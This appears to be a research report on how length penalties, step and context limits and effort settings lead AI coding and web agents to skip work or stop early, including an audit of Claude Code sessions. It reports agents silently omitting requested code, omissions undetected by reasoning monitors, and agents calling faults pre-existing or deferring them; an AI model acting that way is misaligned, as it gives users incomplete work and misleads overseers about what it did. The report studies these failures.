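This comparison has a better control than the spelling task because it includes a copy trained without the penalty. The control is imperfect, since the compressed copy also trained for 60 more steps. The researchers chose the two exercises because accuracy had fallen so much on them, so the results show how the model fails but not how often it would fail on refactoring in general.

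### An omission that the reasoning did not mention

The researchers used a language model to search the compressed model's reasoning for any indication that it would leave out methods, and found none. A developer who monitors reasoning for signs of skipped work would therefore have missed the omission.

One possible reason is that models settle some choices before they write about them. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity could be used to predict whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Altering that activity reversed the choice in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the model's reasoning often justified the new choice. This makes it less surprising that a model would leave out a method without saying so, although leaving out a method isn't the same as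 calling a tool.

In another test, however, the penalty made the model more likely to disclose what had influenced its answer. The researchers added a hint, such as a professor's opinion, to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. The more training had shortened a model's mathematics answers, the more often its reasoning mentioned relying on the hint. This held for Qwen3-4B and two other models, of seven and eight billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B, about 59% of the increase remained after the researchers accounted for the shorter answers.

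Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite, but they searched the reasoning for words like "professor". That method also counts reasoning as candid if it mentions the professor but then presents the answer as independent. When the researchers regraded Arora and Zanette's models and required the reasoning to name the hint as a reason for the answer, candour rose with the penalty there too. The researchers have no good explanation for the increase.

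### Whether the model kept to the essence of the task

The researchers don't find these shortcuts very worrying. In their view, the model made every important change in the refactoring task and left out only code that already existed. The reordering test supports this view, and a programmer who wanted only the changed parts might have preferred the shorter answer.

But the user had asked for the complete, working code. A class without its last methods fails when another part of the program calls one of them, and a user who pastes it over the old version loses code. The argument doesn't fit the spelling task either, because checking each word was the main part of that task, and the model that skipped it gave a wrong answer.

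The refactoring model also had all the code in its prompt, so it could determine that the later methods needed no changes. An agent often has only part of the code. If a user asks for a review of 80 files because nobody knows where the problems are, an agent that has opened 11 of them can't determine whether the other 69 matter. If it has learned to skip whatever looks inessential, it has to guess which files those are.

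### Ordinary requests and refusals

The penalty made no visible difference on ordinary requests. The researchers gave 100 real chat prompts to the copies trained at α = 0 and α = 0.4. A language model compared the answers for confident falsehoods, confusion, inappropriate tone, and too little or too much information, and the results were very similar.

This is the cleanest comparison in the experiment because the two copies had equal amounts of training, but it is too small to detect a rare fault. A rise from 2% to 5% in the share of answers with missing information would be three extra cases. Chat prompts also seldom require the long, repetitive work that the model skipped in the other two tasks.

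On 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception, the penalised models gave curt refusals more often and refusals with an explanation less often. The overall refusal rate changed only slightly, rising for some models and falling for others.

### Brevity learned from mathematics in other models

Nobody appears to have repeated the spelling or refactoring test on another model. Several teams have trained models to be brief on mathematics, and those models usually became briefer on other subjects too. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its training method shortened answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by over 70% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and over 55% for a 7-billion-parameter one. *SmartThinker* (2026) reports shorter and more accurate answers on MMLU and two programming benchmarks.

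Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such transfer in *Anti-Length Shift*. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning made models write more even on problems the models already solved every time, although such problems give GRPO nothing to learn from. The same weights handle easy and hard problems, so a habit of rechecking learned on hard ones also appears on easy ones.

Their own method uses this in reverse by cutting off only unusually long answers, and only when every attempt at the problem was correct. The cutoff affected fewer than 0.5% of answers in training, yet the model's answers became shorter overall. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers shrank from 3,265 tokens to 2,019, while its accuracy rose from 81.9% to 85.1%.

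Some of that improvement may come from the extra training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 64.7% to 70.7%, but DeepScaleR, a rival without the cut-offs, scored 69.6%. LC-R1, another method for shortening mathematics answers, lowered the same model's score to 59.8%, so the effect evidently depends on how a developer shortens the answers.

The best evidence from a large model is in Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters, in alternating phases with and without a token budget. This cut its output by 25–30% with little effect on its scores. When the training covered only mathematics and programming, answers also got shorter on two tests of science and general knowledge, and accuracy fell slightly.

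Moonshot says the training removed mostly redundant text, such as repeated verification and mechanical calculation. That text may well be unnecessary on a science question, but repeated, mechanical checking is almost all of the work in finding a spelling mistake in 2,500 tokens, and much of the work in reviewing 80 files.

The report also describes "length-overfitting", in which models trained under rigid budgets often couldn't use more tokens when they later had them, and fell back on truncated reasoning. This resembles an effort-minimising default more closely than anything in the benchmark scores does. Moonshot, which trains large commercial models, introduced the alternating phases to prevent it.

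Benchmarks like MMLU and HumanEval are poorly suited to finding omissions, because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter and a short program either passes its tests or fails. A model could keep its scores on both and still stop halfway through copying the code for a class.

In broader tests, shortening models' reasoning had side effects, but they followed no consistent pattern. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models whose reasoning had been shortened with their originals on safety, unanswerable questions and questions in 29 languages. One method, *L1* (2025), uses reinforcement learning to control reasoning length. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered the rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 68.8% to 58.8%, but raised the share of unanswerable questions the model recognised from 75.8% to 79.0%. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rate of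 safe responses hardly changed, and recognition of unanswerable questions fell from 51.0% to 34.6%.

The shortened Qwen3-8B also completed more harmful multi-step tasks with tools, 61.7% compared with 55.5%. A general tendency to do less would have lowered this figure. However, a model that refuses less often will also complete more tasks, so this isn't a clean test of effort.

### Penalties on agents

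All the Qwen3-4B results come from single answers, and Wu and Chen's team left agents for later work. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report the closest result for an agent in *Beyond the Verdict*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to find faults in programs. The agent can write and run its own tests, and it succeeds on a faulty program if it produces an input that makes the program fail. Their length penalty applied to an attempt only if it was among the longest quarter for its problem and had earned nearly full marks.

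With the penalty on throughout training, the median attempt first shrank from 25,900 tokens to 17,200, and the success rate peaked at 62.3%. The median attempt then shrank to 12,900 tokens, the median number of turns fell from 10 to 7, and the success rate dropped to 59.1%. The early drop in length came mostly from fewer attempts running out of time, while the later drop came with slightly worse fault-finding. Deng and colleagues therefore switched the penalty on and off, much as Moonshot did. The result shows an agent taking fewer steps and finding fewer faults under a penalty that didn't apply to failed attempts, but it isn't evidence of transfer, because the agent was doing the task it had trained on.

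Cursor trained its commercial coding agent with a penalty of this kind, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The penalty depends on a weighted mix of tokens, tool calls and turns. It grows more slowly as a run gets longer, so skipping the last of 80 files reduces it by less than skipping the last of 10. Cursor says the model learned efficient habits from the penalty, such as making several tool calls at once, which does the same work in fewer turns. Cursor also penalises the model for leaving items on its to-do list unfinished, which suggests that the company had seen its agents do so.

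## Episodes cut short: step limits, context limits and Claude Haiku 4.5

An agent could learn to take fewer steps even if its reward contained no length penalty, because every training episode has a maximum length. The developer sets an episode horizon, which is the maximum number of steps, and the model's context window also limits the episode. If training episodes often end at such a limit, the agent may learn to finish early and may keep the habit when a user allows it to work longer. Small experiments support this explanation, though further training with a higher limit often weakens the habit. For commercial agents, the main evidence is a short passage from Anthropic and one customer's observations.

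### When quick work earns more

Suppose an agent can do a task in two ways. The thorough strategy succeeds 90% of the time if it gets to finish. The quick strategy succeeds 70% of the time and always finishes. A rollout that hits the limit scores 0. If the thorough strategy finishes within the limit in a fraction $f$ of its rollouts, it earns $0.9f$ on average, so the quick strategy earns more when

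$$0.9f < 0.7, \qquad \text{that is, when } f < 0.78.$$

Training will therefore favour quick work once the limit stops a little over a fifth of the thorough rollouts.

This can happen even if a typical thorough run fits within the limit. Suppose the limit is 50 steps and the lengths of thorough runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15. The thorough strategy then earns less than the quick one once its average run exceeds about 39 steps. An agent that switches to the quick strategy because of the limit may finish with most of its steps unused.

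A discount can have the same effect without stopping any rollouts. In reinforcement learning, developers sometimes multiply a reward by a factor γ, at most 1, for every step the agent takes before receiving it. If the thorough strategy needs 40 more steps than the quick one, the quick one earns more when

$$0.9\,\gamma^{40} < 0.7, \qquad \text{that is, when } \gamma < 0.994.$$

A discount of 0.99 looks mild, but it would reduce the thorough strategy's average reward to 0.60.

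Several recent recipes for training agents don't discount future rewards. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) and *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) both set γ to 1. Two other teams, whose experiments with step limits are discussed below, also reward the final outcome without a discount. *Magistral* (2025), the paper on Mistral's first reasoning model, gives every token in an answer the same credit.

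*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It trains an agent to improve over three attempts at the same task, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step and 0.6 from one attempt to the next. Success earns 10 and failure −10, so discounting shrinks the penalty for a late failure as well as the reward for a late success. Ignoring the links between attempts, the quick strategy would earn 4 before discounting and the other 8. The quick one would therefore have to save 14 steps to be better, but none of MAGE's tasks allows more than 12 turns. If success earned 1 and failure 0, saving five steps would be enough.

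Discounting is therefore unlikely to be a common cause of low effort, unless commercial developers train their models quite differently. Step and context limits are a more plausible cause, and their effect depends on what the developer does with the rollouts that hit them.

### How developers score unfinished rollouts

The simplest way to score an unfinished rollout is to treat it as a failure. Zhang and colleagues stop any rollout that reaches the limit and give it a score of 0. An agent that was 49 files into a careful review then gets the same score as one that got everything wrong. If other attempts at the task did better, training makes all of the careful agent's steps less likely, including opening the files.

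A developer can instead leave unfinished rollouts out of training, which researchers call masking. *MiroMind-M1* (2025), which describes a mathematics model, reports discarding any answer that was still incomplete after 16,000 tokens. In the example above, masking would remove the advantage of quick work, because the thorough strategy succeeds in 90% of the rollouts it finishes.

But masking can't help if the limit is too short for a thorough attempt to finish. If an agent has 50 steps and needs one for each of 80 files, masking removes every attempt at a complete review from the training data. The agent can then learn only from reviews that skip files, and a lax grader will reward some of those.

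Masking also removes the penalty for rambling, so an agent could avoid a bad score by never finishing. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes raising another reasoning model's output limit in stages from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens. Failed answers grew longer much faster than successful ones and often reached the limit first. If this is typical, many unfinished rollouts would have failed anyway, which gives a developer a good reason to score them 0.

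A soft penalty starts shortly before the limit, so the model gets some warning. Magistral's penalty for an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens is

$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0, & |y|\le l_{\max}-l_{\text{cache}}\\[2pt] -0.1\cdot\dfrac{|y|-l_{\max}+l_{\text{cache}}}{l_{\text{cache}}}, & l_{\max}-l_{\text{cache}}<|y|\le l_{\max}\\[6pt] -0.1, & |y|>l_{\max}.\end{cases}$$

Here $l_{\max}$ is the length at which the penalty reaches its maximum, and $l_{\text{cache}}$ is the number of tokens over which it rises to that maximum. With $l_{\max}=32{,}000$ and $l_{\text{cache}}=8{,}000$, an answer of up to 24,000 tokens has no penalty, and one of 28,000 tokens has a penalty of 0.05.

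This penalty is small compared with the reward for a correct answer. In the required format, a correct answer earns 1.0 and a wrong one earns 0.1, apart from a small bonus for using the user's language. Even if the thorough strategy always incurred the full penalty, it would average 0.81, compared with 0.73 for the quick one. The penalty would favour the quick strategy only if its success rate were within about 11 percentage points of the thorough one's. Failing to finish loses far more reward, because an answer that breaks off during its reasoning lacks the required format and earns nothing for its content. Magistral's formula therefore mainly encourages the model to finish before the limit, and gives it no reason to shorten answers that are far below that limit.

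Yang and colleagues start their penalty at half the maximum length:

$$r_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0, & L<\tfrac12 L_{\max}\\[2pt] \dfrac{L-\frac12 L_{\max}}{L_{\max}-\frac12 L_{\max}}, & \tfrac12 L_{\max}\le L<L_{\max}\\[6pt] 1, & L\ge L_{\max}.\end{cases}$$

They multiply this by 1 in a box-pushing puzzle and by 2 in two games, so a response can lose at most a tenth of the reward for winning in the puzzle and a fifth in the games. A response at 60% of the maximum already loses some reward even though it is unlikely to hit the limit, so this works more like an ordinary length penalty. $L$ appears to count the tokens in a response rather than turns, which would discourage long reasoning more than extra actions.

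MAGE also gives 0 to an attempt with no clear success or failure, compared with −10 for a failure. If attempts that run out of turns also get 0, the quick strategy in the example would earn more than the thorough one only if the limit stopped over half of the thorough rollouts. Penalizing failure more than running out of time can therefore keep thorough work more rewarding than quick work, but it also gives an agent that is about to lose a reason to stall.

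### Training web agents with five steps

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, tested how a step limit in training affects an agent's later behaviour. They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. Most of these tasks take about six steps. They trained separate versions of the model with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps, then tested each on 62 other tasks with a limit of 30.

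The copy trained with five steps learned quickly at first, but its performance fell with more training. As the hypothesis predicts, it often ended its attempts too soon during the tests, although it had six times as many steps as in training.

Shen's team trained the model to imitate only the successful attempts. It discarded attempts that hit the limit, so training never penalized long attempts. The model presumably learned to stop early because every success it imitated was at most five steps long, much as the LongWriter models wrote only as much as their training examples contained. Masking the attempts that hit the limit wouldn't have prevented this, because discarding them already had the same effect.

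Shen and colleagues point out that a five-step limit also reduces the amount of training data, because fewer attempts succeed and each success is shorter. Having less data could explain some of the fall in performance, but it is a less obvious explanation for why an agent would end an attempt with 20 or more steps left.

Even before Shen's team trained it with any step limit, the Gemma agent stopped too early, so those limits can't be the only cause. When the agent signalled that it had finished, the researchers asked it to think again. It changed its action about a quarter of the time, and its success rate rose from 23% to at least 28%, so it could evidently do more than it did by default. In one case, the agent was supposed to change an address but stopped once it saw the right address on the page. After the prompt, it noticed the mistake and went to edit the entry.

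In a larger experiment, the team trained agents on about 128,000 computer-generated tasks on real websites. With a fixed limit of ten steps, the agents' attempts kept getting shorter as training went on. They also became less and less likely to go back to earlier pages or use the search engine.

Another agent could take at most ten steps per attempt at first, and later up to 30. Its attempts also became shorter at first, then longer once the limit rose. One of its tasks was to find the baking temperature in an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and 50 reviews. Early in training, the agent stuck with the first recipe it found and kept retrying it. After the limit rose, it went back to the list and tried other recipes until one met all the criteria.

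### Why a long limit from the start can backfire

Shen and colleagues found that giving an agent more steps throughout training can make it worse, even though this is the obvious remedy if short limits teach agents to stop early. The table shows success rates on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, and on the full WebArena.

| Step limit in training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
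| No further training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| 10, rising to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

On WebVoyager, training with a 30-step limit from the start lowered the agent's success rate by more than 10 percentage points. Long successful attempts usually include many steps that contributed nothing, and training on the whole attempt reinforces those steps too. In the smaller experiment, the copy with a 20-step limit initially learned to go back and try random links because these actions had appeared in successful attempts.

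The researchers compared two schedules for raising the limit $h$ over training iterations $i$:

$$h_i=\min(h_{\min}+i,\;h_{\max}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_i=\min(h_{\min}\cdot i,\;h_{\max}).$$

With a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30, the multiplicative schedule reaches 30 in the third iteration, while the additive one is at about 20 after ten iterations. The multiplicative schedule scored higher, at 32.25% compared with 29.5%, but this is a difference of about two tasks out of 62, which is weak evidence for one schedule over the other.

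A higher limit also didn't make the agent thorough in general. The agent with the rising limit did much worse than the one with ten steps on Amazon tasks (48.3% compared with 74.1%) and GitHub tasks (45.2% compared with 70.9%). It sometimes left the site to search the web when it could have used the site's own filters. In another task, it had to find a software project from 2022, but it submitted one from 2021 after noting in its reasoning that the year was wrong.

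*AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in agents that answer questions with a search engine. An agent with ten turns improved faster at first than one with five, but its performance soon collapsed. The agent with five turns trained more stably and then stopped improving. The paper's method raises the turn limit by a set amount after each phase of training. Compared with the paper's ordinary training, this method increased a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 34% to 38.25% on the search questions, from 22% to 26% on WebArena, and from 89% to 91% in a crafting game.

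Such collapses can have causes other than long limits. Wang and colleagues gave their *RAGEN* agents at most five turns, but training still collapsed in some simple games as the agents' reasoning turned into repetitive templates. Even when the prompt told these agents to reason first, they often went back to acting directly if reasoning brought no extra reward. Effort can therefore fall when extra work earns nothing, even without a discount.

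How many steps an agent needs depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues trained the same small model with limits from 10 to 80 steps on two benchmarks. On AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps for email, shopping and payments, the success rate for the best of eight attempts rose from about 17% with a limit of ten steps to about 60% with 30, then stayed near that level up to a limit of 60. On BFCL, which tests calling software functions, results varied little across limits from 20 to 50.

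Raising the step limit from 15 to 50 increased average success on AppWorld from 21.5% to 31.1%. On BFCL, where training became unstable, it lowered average success from 66.9% to 60.4%. Midway through training, the median successful AppWorld run took 14 steps, and one in ten took more than 37. A limit of 15 would have stopped almost half of these successful runs.

These scores don't distinguish agents that stopped on their own from agents that ran out of steps. They show that a short limit can reduce success, but they are weaker evidence of a habit of stopping early than Shen's tests, in which the five-step agent had plenty of steps left.

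Zhang's team also built a controller that sets the limit from the agent's own successes. At each update, it takes the length within which 90% of recent successes finished, adds ten steps of headroom, and moves the current limit $K$ a tenth of the way there:

$$K_{t+1}=0.9\,K_t+0.1\,(P_{90}+10).$$

This gave the highest average success rates on both benchmarks (39.5% and 71.6%). A schedule like Shen's, which raised the limit regardless of how the agent was doing, scored only 55.8% on BFCL, well below the score with a fixed limit of 15.

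Without headroom, the limit fell to about seven steps and success on AppWorld fell to 15.4%. Only runs that finish within the current limit can succeed, so a limit based on the lengths of successful runs can never rise, and it falls further whenever those runs get shorter. A developer who set limits from the typical length of successful runs could create the same loop by accident.

It is less clear whether this loop caused the low score. With five steps of headroom, the limit settled at about 23 steps, but the agent succeeded only 12.1% of the time. Zhang's team notes that neighbouring settings differed about as much as repeated runs of the same setting.

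### Whether the habit outlasts the limit

Experiments on reasoning models provide more evidence about persistence, although they limit the tokens in one answer rather than the steps in a run. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) describes models trained on mathematics with different token limits and all tested with a limit of 4,096. Raising the training limit beyond 256 tokens brought no clear improvement on problems like those in training, but it continued to improve accuracy on unfamiliar problems.

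The short limits therefore did lasting harm, but only on problems unlike those in training. A developer who tested a model only on familiar tasks would conclude that a short limit was enough. Similarly, an agent that reviews ten files well in training could do poorly when asked to review 80.

In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a first training stage with a limit of 8,000 tokens cut a model's average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. The model kept its answers short even though the test allowed 32,000 tokens. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition stayed about the same, so most of the lost text was probably unnecessary for those problems.

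Such models can give longer answers if training continues with a higher limit. Skywork's answers got longer again in later stages, and its accuracy improved. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), raising the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens increased the average answer from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens within 500 training steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62% over the same period. MiroMind-M1's answers also got longer once its limit rose from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

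Some developers consider the early compression useful. According to *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a stage limited to 8,000 tokens lowered a model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.4% to 44.6%, but the model then improved faster in the next stage than one that had skipped the 8,000-token stage. The paper suggests this happened because the model had learned to reason concisely before it was given more tokens.

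Other models didn't recover. *K2-Think* (2025) describes a model that had learned from examples of up to 32,000 tokens. It was then trained with a limit of 16,000 tokens before the original limit was restored, and it performed substantially worse than without the shorter stage. The paper suggests that the cut may have disrupted reasoning patterns the model had already learned. The training problems also hadn't been filtered to suit the shorter limit.

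*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a similar result for programming models. Small initial limits made outputs shorter and less varied, and the effect remained after the limit rose. The damage was worse when the limit was tighter or training was longer, and beyond a certain point the models hardly recovered. This might partly explain the conflicting results, since a brief or mild limit may do little lasting harm. It doesn't fully explain them, because K2-Think's 16,000-token limit was looser than the 8,000-token limit from which other models recovered.

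An agent's users benefit from recovery only if the developer has already provided the extra training, because a released agent doesn't keep learning from longer tasks. The limits in the last stages of training therefore probably matter most. Even a generous final limit may be too short to prepare the agent for a job that takes much longer than anything in training.

### What Anthropic reported about Claude Haiku 4.5

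Commercial developers seldom discuss how these limits affect their agents, but Anthropic does in its October 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. It explains that as models become more capable, their reinforcement learning episodes reach the context window limit more often. Haiku 4.5 had a context window of 200,000 tokens at release.

In response, Anthropic trained the model with precise information about how much of its context window it had used. According to the card, the model learned when and how to wrap up near the limit, and to work more persistently when the limit was far away. Anthropic found this measure, "along with others", effective at limiting agentic "laziness".

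Knowing how much room it has could help an agent decide when to be thorough. Suppose half of its tasks leave enough room for a thorough run and half don't. The thorough strategy succeeds 90% of the time when there is enough room and never when there isn't, while the quick strategy succeeds 70% of the time in both cases. An agent that can't tell how much room it has does best by always being quick, because always being thorough would succeed only 45% of the time. If it can tell, it can be thorough when there is enough room and quick when there isn't, which raises its success rate to 80%. It then has no reason to rush when there is enough room, even though the reward hasn't changed.

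Anthropic's account fits this explanation well. It connects limits in training with early stopping in a commercial model, and it comes from the company that trained the model. But Anthropic published no figures for the improvement and no test of context awareness without the other measures, so context awareness could have contributed a lot or a little. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it scored the episodes that were cut short by the limits, so it is unclear how strongly training had favoured finishing early.

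A model might also stop early because it has no information about how much of its context window is left. In that case, the measure would have reduced early stopping by supplying that information, even if short training episodes hadn't caused the problem.

### How Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved near its limit

Knowing about the context window can also make an agent stop too soon if it misjudges the remaining space. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, rebuilt it around Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) calls the model the first the company had seen that was aware of its own context window. As the model approached the limit, it summarised its progress and moved more quickly to finish the task.

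Sometimes it did this far too early, taking shortcuts or leaving tasks incomplete when it appeared to treat the limit as near but still had plenty of room. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Instructions at the start of the prompt weren't enough to stop the behaviour, so Cognition added reminders at the end as well.

Cognition got better results by turning on a version of the model with a one-million-token window but capping use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally, without the rushed shortcuts. Its usable context was still 200,000 tokens, so the improvement must have come from the model overestimating how much context it had.

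This is useful evidence because the usable space stayed the same while the apparent limit changed. It also shows that Sonnet 4.5 could do the fuller work. But Cognition didn't publish how often the model rushed with each window, and its report covers only one model in one product. The company had also been changing its prompts to discourage the behaviour, which makes the size of the effect hard to judge.

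The model's other habits changed with how much context space it appeared to have. It ran more commands in parallel early on and became more cautious as the window filled. It wrote more notes to itself near the end, and occasionally used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. Cognition took the change in parallel commands as a sign that Anthropic had trained the model to anticipate how much output its tools would produce.

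Anthropic trained both Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 to use information about how many tokens they have left, according to its developer documentation. Sonnet's rushing may have been a side effect of that training. A model that has learned to finish near the limit will finish too soon if it underestimates how many tokens remain. This is a guess, but it would explain how the same measure could reduce early stopping in one situation and cause it in another.

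But rushing near an apparent limit can't easily explain all skipped work. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, agents left files unopened even when the job would have filled only a small part of the context window. A context limit could explain this only if the models greatly misjudged their remaining space, or if training under limits had taught them to finish early even when no limit was near. The five-step web agent is evidence that the second can happen, at least in a small model with a very tight limit.

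## Effort settings: the Claude Code complaints of early 2026

A company can make an agent do less work without retraining it by lowering its effort setting. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, then reversed the change about five weeks later after users complained. But in the most detailed logs of the decline, the agent began to read less in mid-February, before the change, so the lower default can't be the whole explanation.

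### What the setting controls

An effort setting is a value, such as "low" or "high", that the product sends to the model with each request. Lydia Hallie, who works on Claude Code, explains in Anthropic's user guide, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), that the setting affects how long the model thinks, how many files it reads, how much it checks, and how far it gets through a long task before it returns to the user. At low effort, the agent is more likely to ask for information than to use tokens to find it.

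Hallie recommends a higher effort level when Claude has skipped a file, failed to run the tests, or given up on a refactor partway through. Users call much the same failures "laziness". According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Effort*, a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, is more likely to "skip a search, stop early, or skip a check" in long agent prompts at low effort.

Anthropic calls the effort setting a "behavioral signal", so its effect depends on how the model has learned to respond to it. The setting doesn't cap the number of tokens.

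### How a model learns to follow a setting

Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, describe a simple way to teach a model what an effort level means:

1. Add a sentence such as "Let's spend 40% effort." to a maths problem, with a percentage drawn at random between 20 and 100.
2. Have the model write 16 answers.
3. Multiply the average length of the correct answers by 2.5, and call the result $T$.
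4. Give a reward of 1 to each correct answer that is shorter than the requested percentage of $T$, and 0 to every other answer.

If the correct answers average 1,000 tokens, the limit is 2,500 tokens at 100% effort, 1,000 at 40% and 500 at 20%. The average includes only correct answers written at the same effort level. Below 40%, an answer therefore has to be shorter than the average correct one to receive any reward. As short answers become more common, the average falls, and so does the limit.

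At the start of training, the percentage had little effect on the length or accuracy of the answers. After training, both generally rose with the percentage. The control also worked on law-school admission questions, although the model had trained only on maths.

DeepSeek does something similar in a commercial model that works as an agent. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the system prompt contains an effort number $b$ from 1 to 100, and training adds this term to the reward:

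$$r^{\text{len}} = -\min\left\{C_{\max},\; k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}, \qquad k(b)=k_0\,e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $L_{\text{norm}}$ is a reference length, and $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible deduction. The factor $k(b)$ sets the deduction per token. It equals $k_0$ at $b_{\min}$, the lowest effort level used in training, and shrinks at a rate set by $\tau$ as $b$ rises. Training compares each attempt only with others at the same effort level, so short attempts at low effort don't put a long attempt at high effort at a disadvantage.

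DeepSeek's public tiers are low ($b=50$), high ($b=75$) and max ($b=100$). If τ were 25, each step up would cut the penalty per token to 37% of its previous value. The penalty never reaches zero, so even at max the formula still rewards shorter reasoning. It doesn't penalise tool calls directly.

Other developers use the same name for different methods. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in the system prompt, while Qwen3 enforces a thinking budget by interrupting its reasoning. Kimi K3's training penalises runs that exceed a token budget for the problem, and in agent tasks the budget includes the text of tool calls.

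Anthropic has disclosed less. Hallie writes that Claude learned during training how to behave at each effort level and that this behaviour is part of the fixed weights, but gives no reward formula.

### How a product picks the default

After Anthropic calibrates the effort levels, the product team picks one as the default, weighing quality against waiting time and token use. The default matters because few people change it. In 2026, Claude Code showed users their effort level at startup and added a selector, but most stayed on medium, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

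A default can also change when a developer moves to a newer model. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort, while Opus 5.5 defaults to medium. Opus 5.5 doesn't necessarily do less work as a result, because the same effort level can produce different amounts of work on different models. Anthropic warns, for example, that each level on Sonnet 5.5 produces a different amount of thinking from the same level on Sonnet 5.

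### Adaptive thinking

Earlier Claude models reasoned within a token budget set by the developer. With adaptive thinking, the model decides at each request whether and how long to reason before responding. An agent sends a new request after every round of tool results, so the model may make this decision dozens of times in one run.

According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort, may skip it on simple queries at medium, and almost always thinks at high. The AWS documentation describes high effort on Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the same way. However, Anthropic's effort documentation says Claude can skip thinking at any level when a request only processes tool results.

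This saves tokens on trivial steps, but the model has to estimate a step's difficulty before reasoning about it. Looking up a version number seems trivial, and a model that skips the reasoning may also skip the lookup and guess the number.

### The audit of 6,852 sessions

In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, AMD's AI director, published an analysis of Claude Code logs on GitHub. TechRadar took a headline from its conclusion, *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*. Ben Vanik, who built the monitoring tools behind the analysis, posted a version titled *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). It covers 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April, mostly from systems programming.

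| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

A programmer usually needs to read code before changing it, so these figures are a reasonable sign of skipped work. The second row may overstate the problem a little, because it counts files missing from the agent's recent tool calls, and the agent may have read some of them earlier in the session.

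Vanik also wrote a script that ran whenever the agent tried to stop. It searched the agent's last message for phrases such as "should I continue" and "good stopping point", and if it found one, it blocked the stop and prompted the agent to keep working. It did this 173 times between 8 and 25 March, and never before then.

Not all of these interventions concerned early stopping. The audit sorts 149 of them into types. In 73, the agent had said that its changes hadn't caused a fault. In 40 it had asked for permission, in 22 it had tried to stop early or put work off to a new session, and in 14 it had labelled a fault as a known limitation or future work. The script could also catch honest messages, because any mention of an "existing bug" triggered it, even if the bug did already exist.

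The zero before 8 March is weak evidence of a change. Vanik built the script in response to these failures and added each phrase after a particular incident, so it probably wasn't running during the good weeks. Searching the older transcripts for the same phrases would be a fairer comparison.

### How the audit estimated reasoning length

Claude Code began hiding the model's reasoning in early March, and by 12 March none of it was visible in the logs. Each block of reasoning still had a signature, a string of characters attached to it. In 7,146 blocks where the text was also available, the length of the signature was closely correlated with the length of the text (0.971), so the audit used signature length to estimate the length of the hidden blocks.

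By this method, the median block fell from about 2,200 characters in the first ten days to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March, then was about 600 after 12 March. The first drop doesn't depend on the hidden blocks, because all the text was still visible in February. But that text may have been a summary of the model's reasoning, so the lengths are only a rough guide.

The estimate is a median over thinking blocks, so it also leaves out the turns in which Claude skips thinking and produces no block.

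### Anthropic's three changes

Anthropic published its postmortem in late April and traced the complaints to three product changes. It reported no change to the models themselves, and developers who used them directly through the API were unaffected.

In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because the program took so long at high effort that it seemed frozen to some users. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Code was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog inside the product, but Fortune (2026) reported that users still accused the company of a lack of transparency. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April, and it set the default for the newer Opus 4.7 one level higher.

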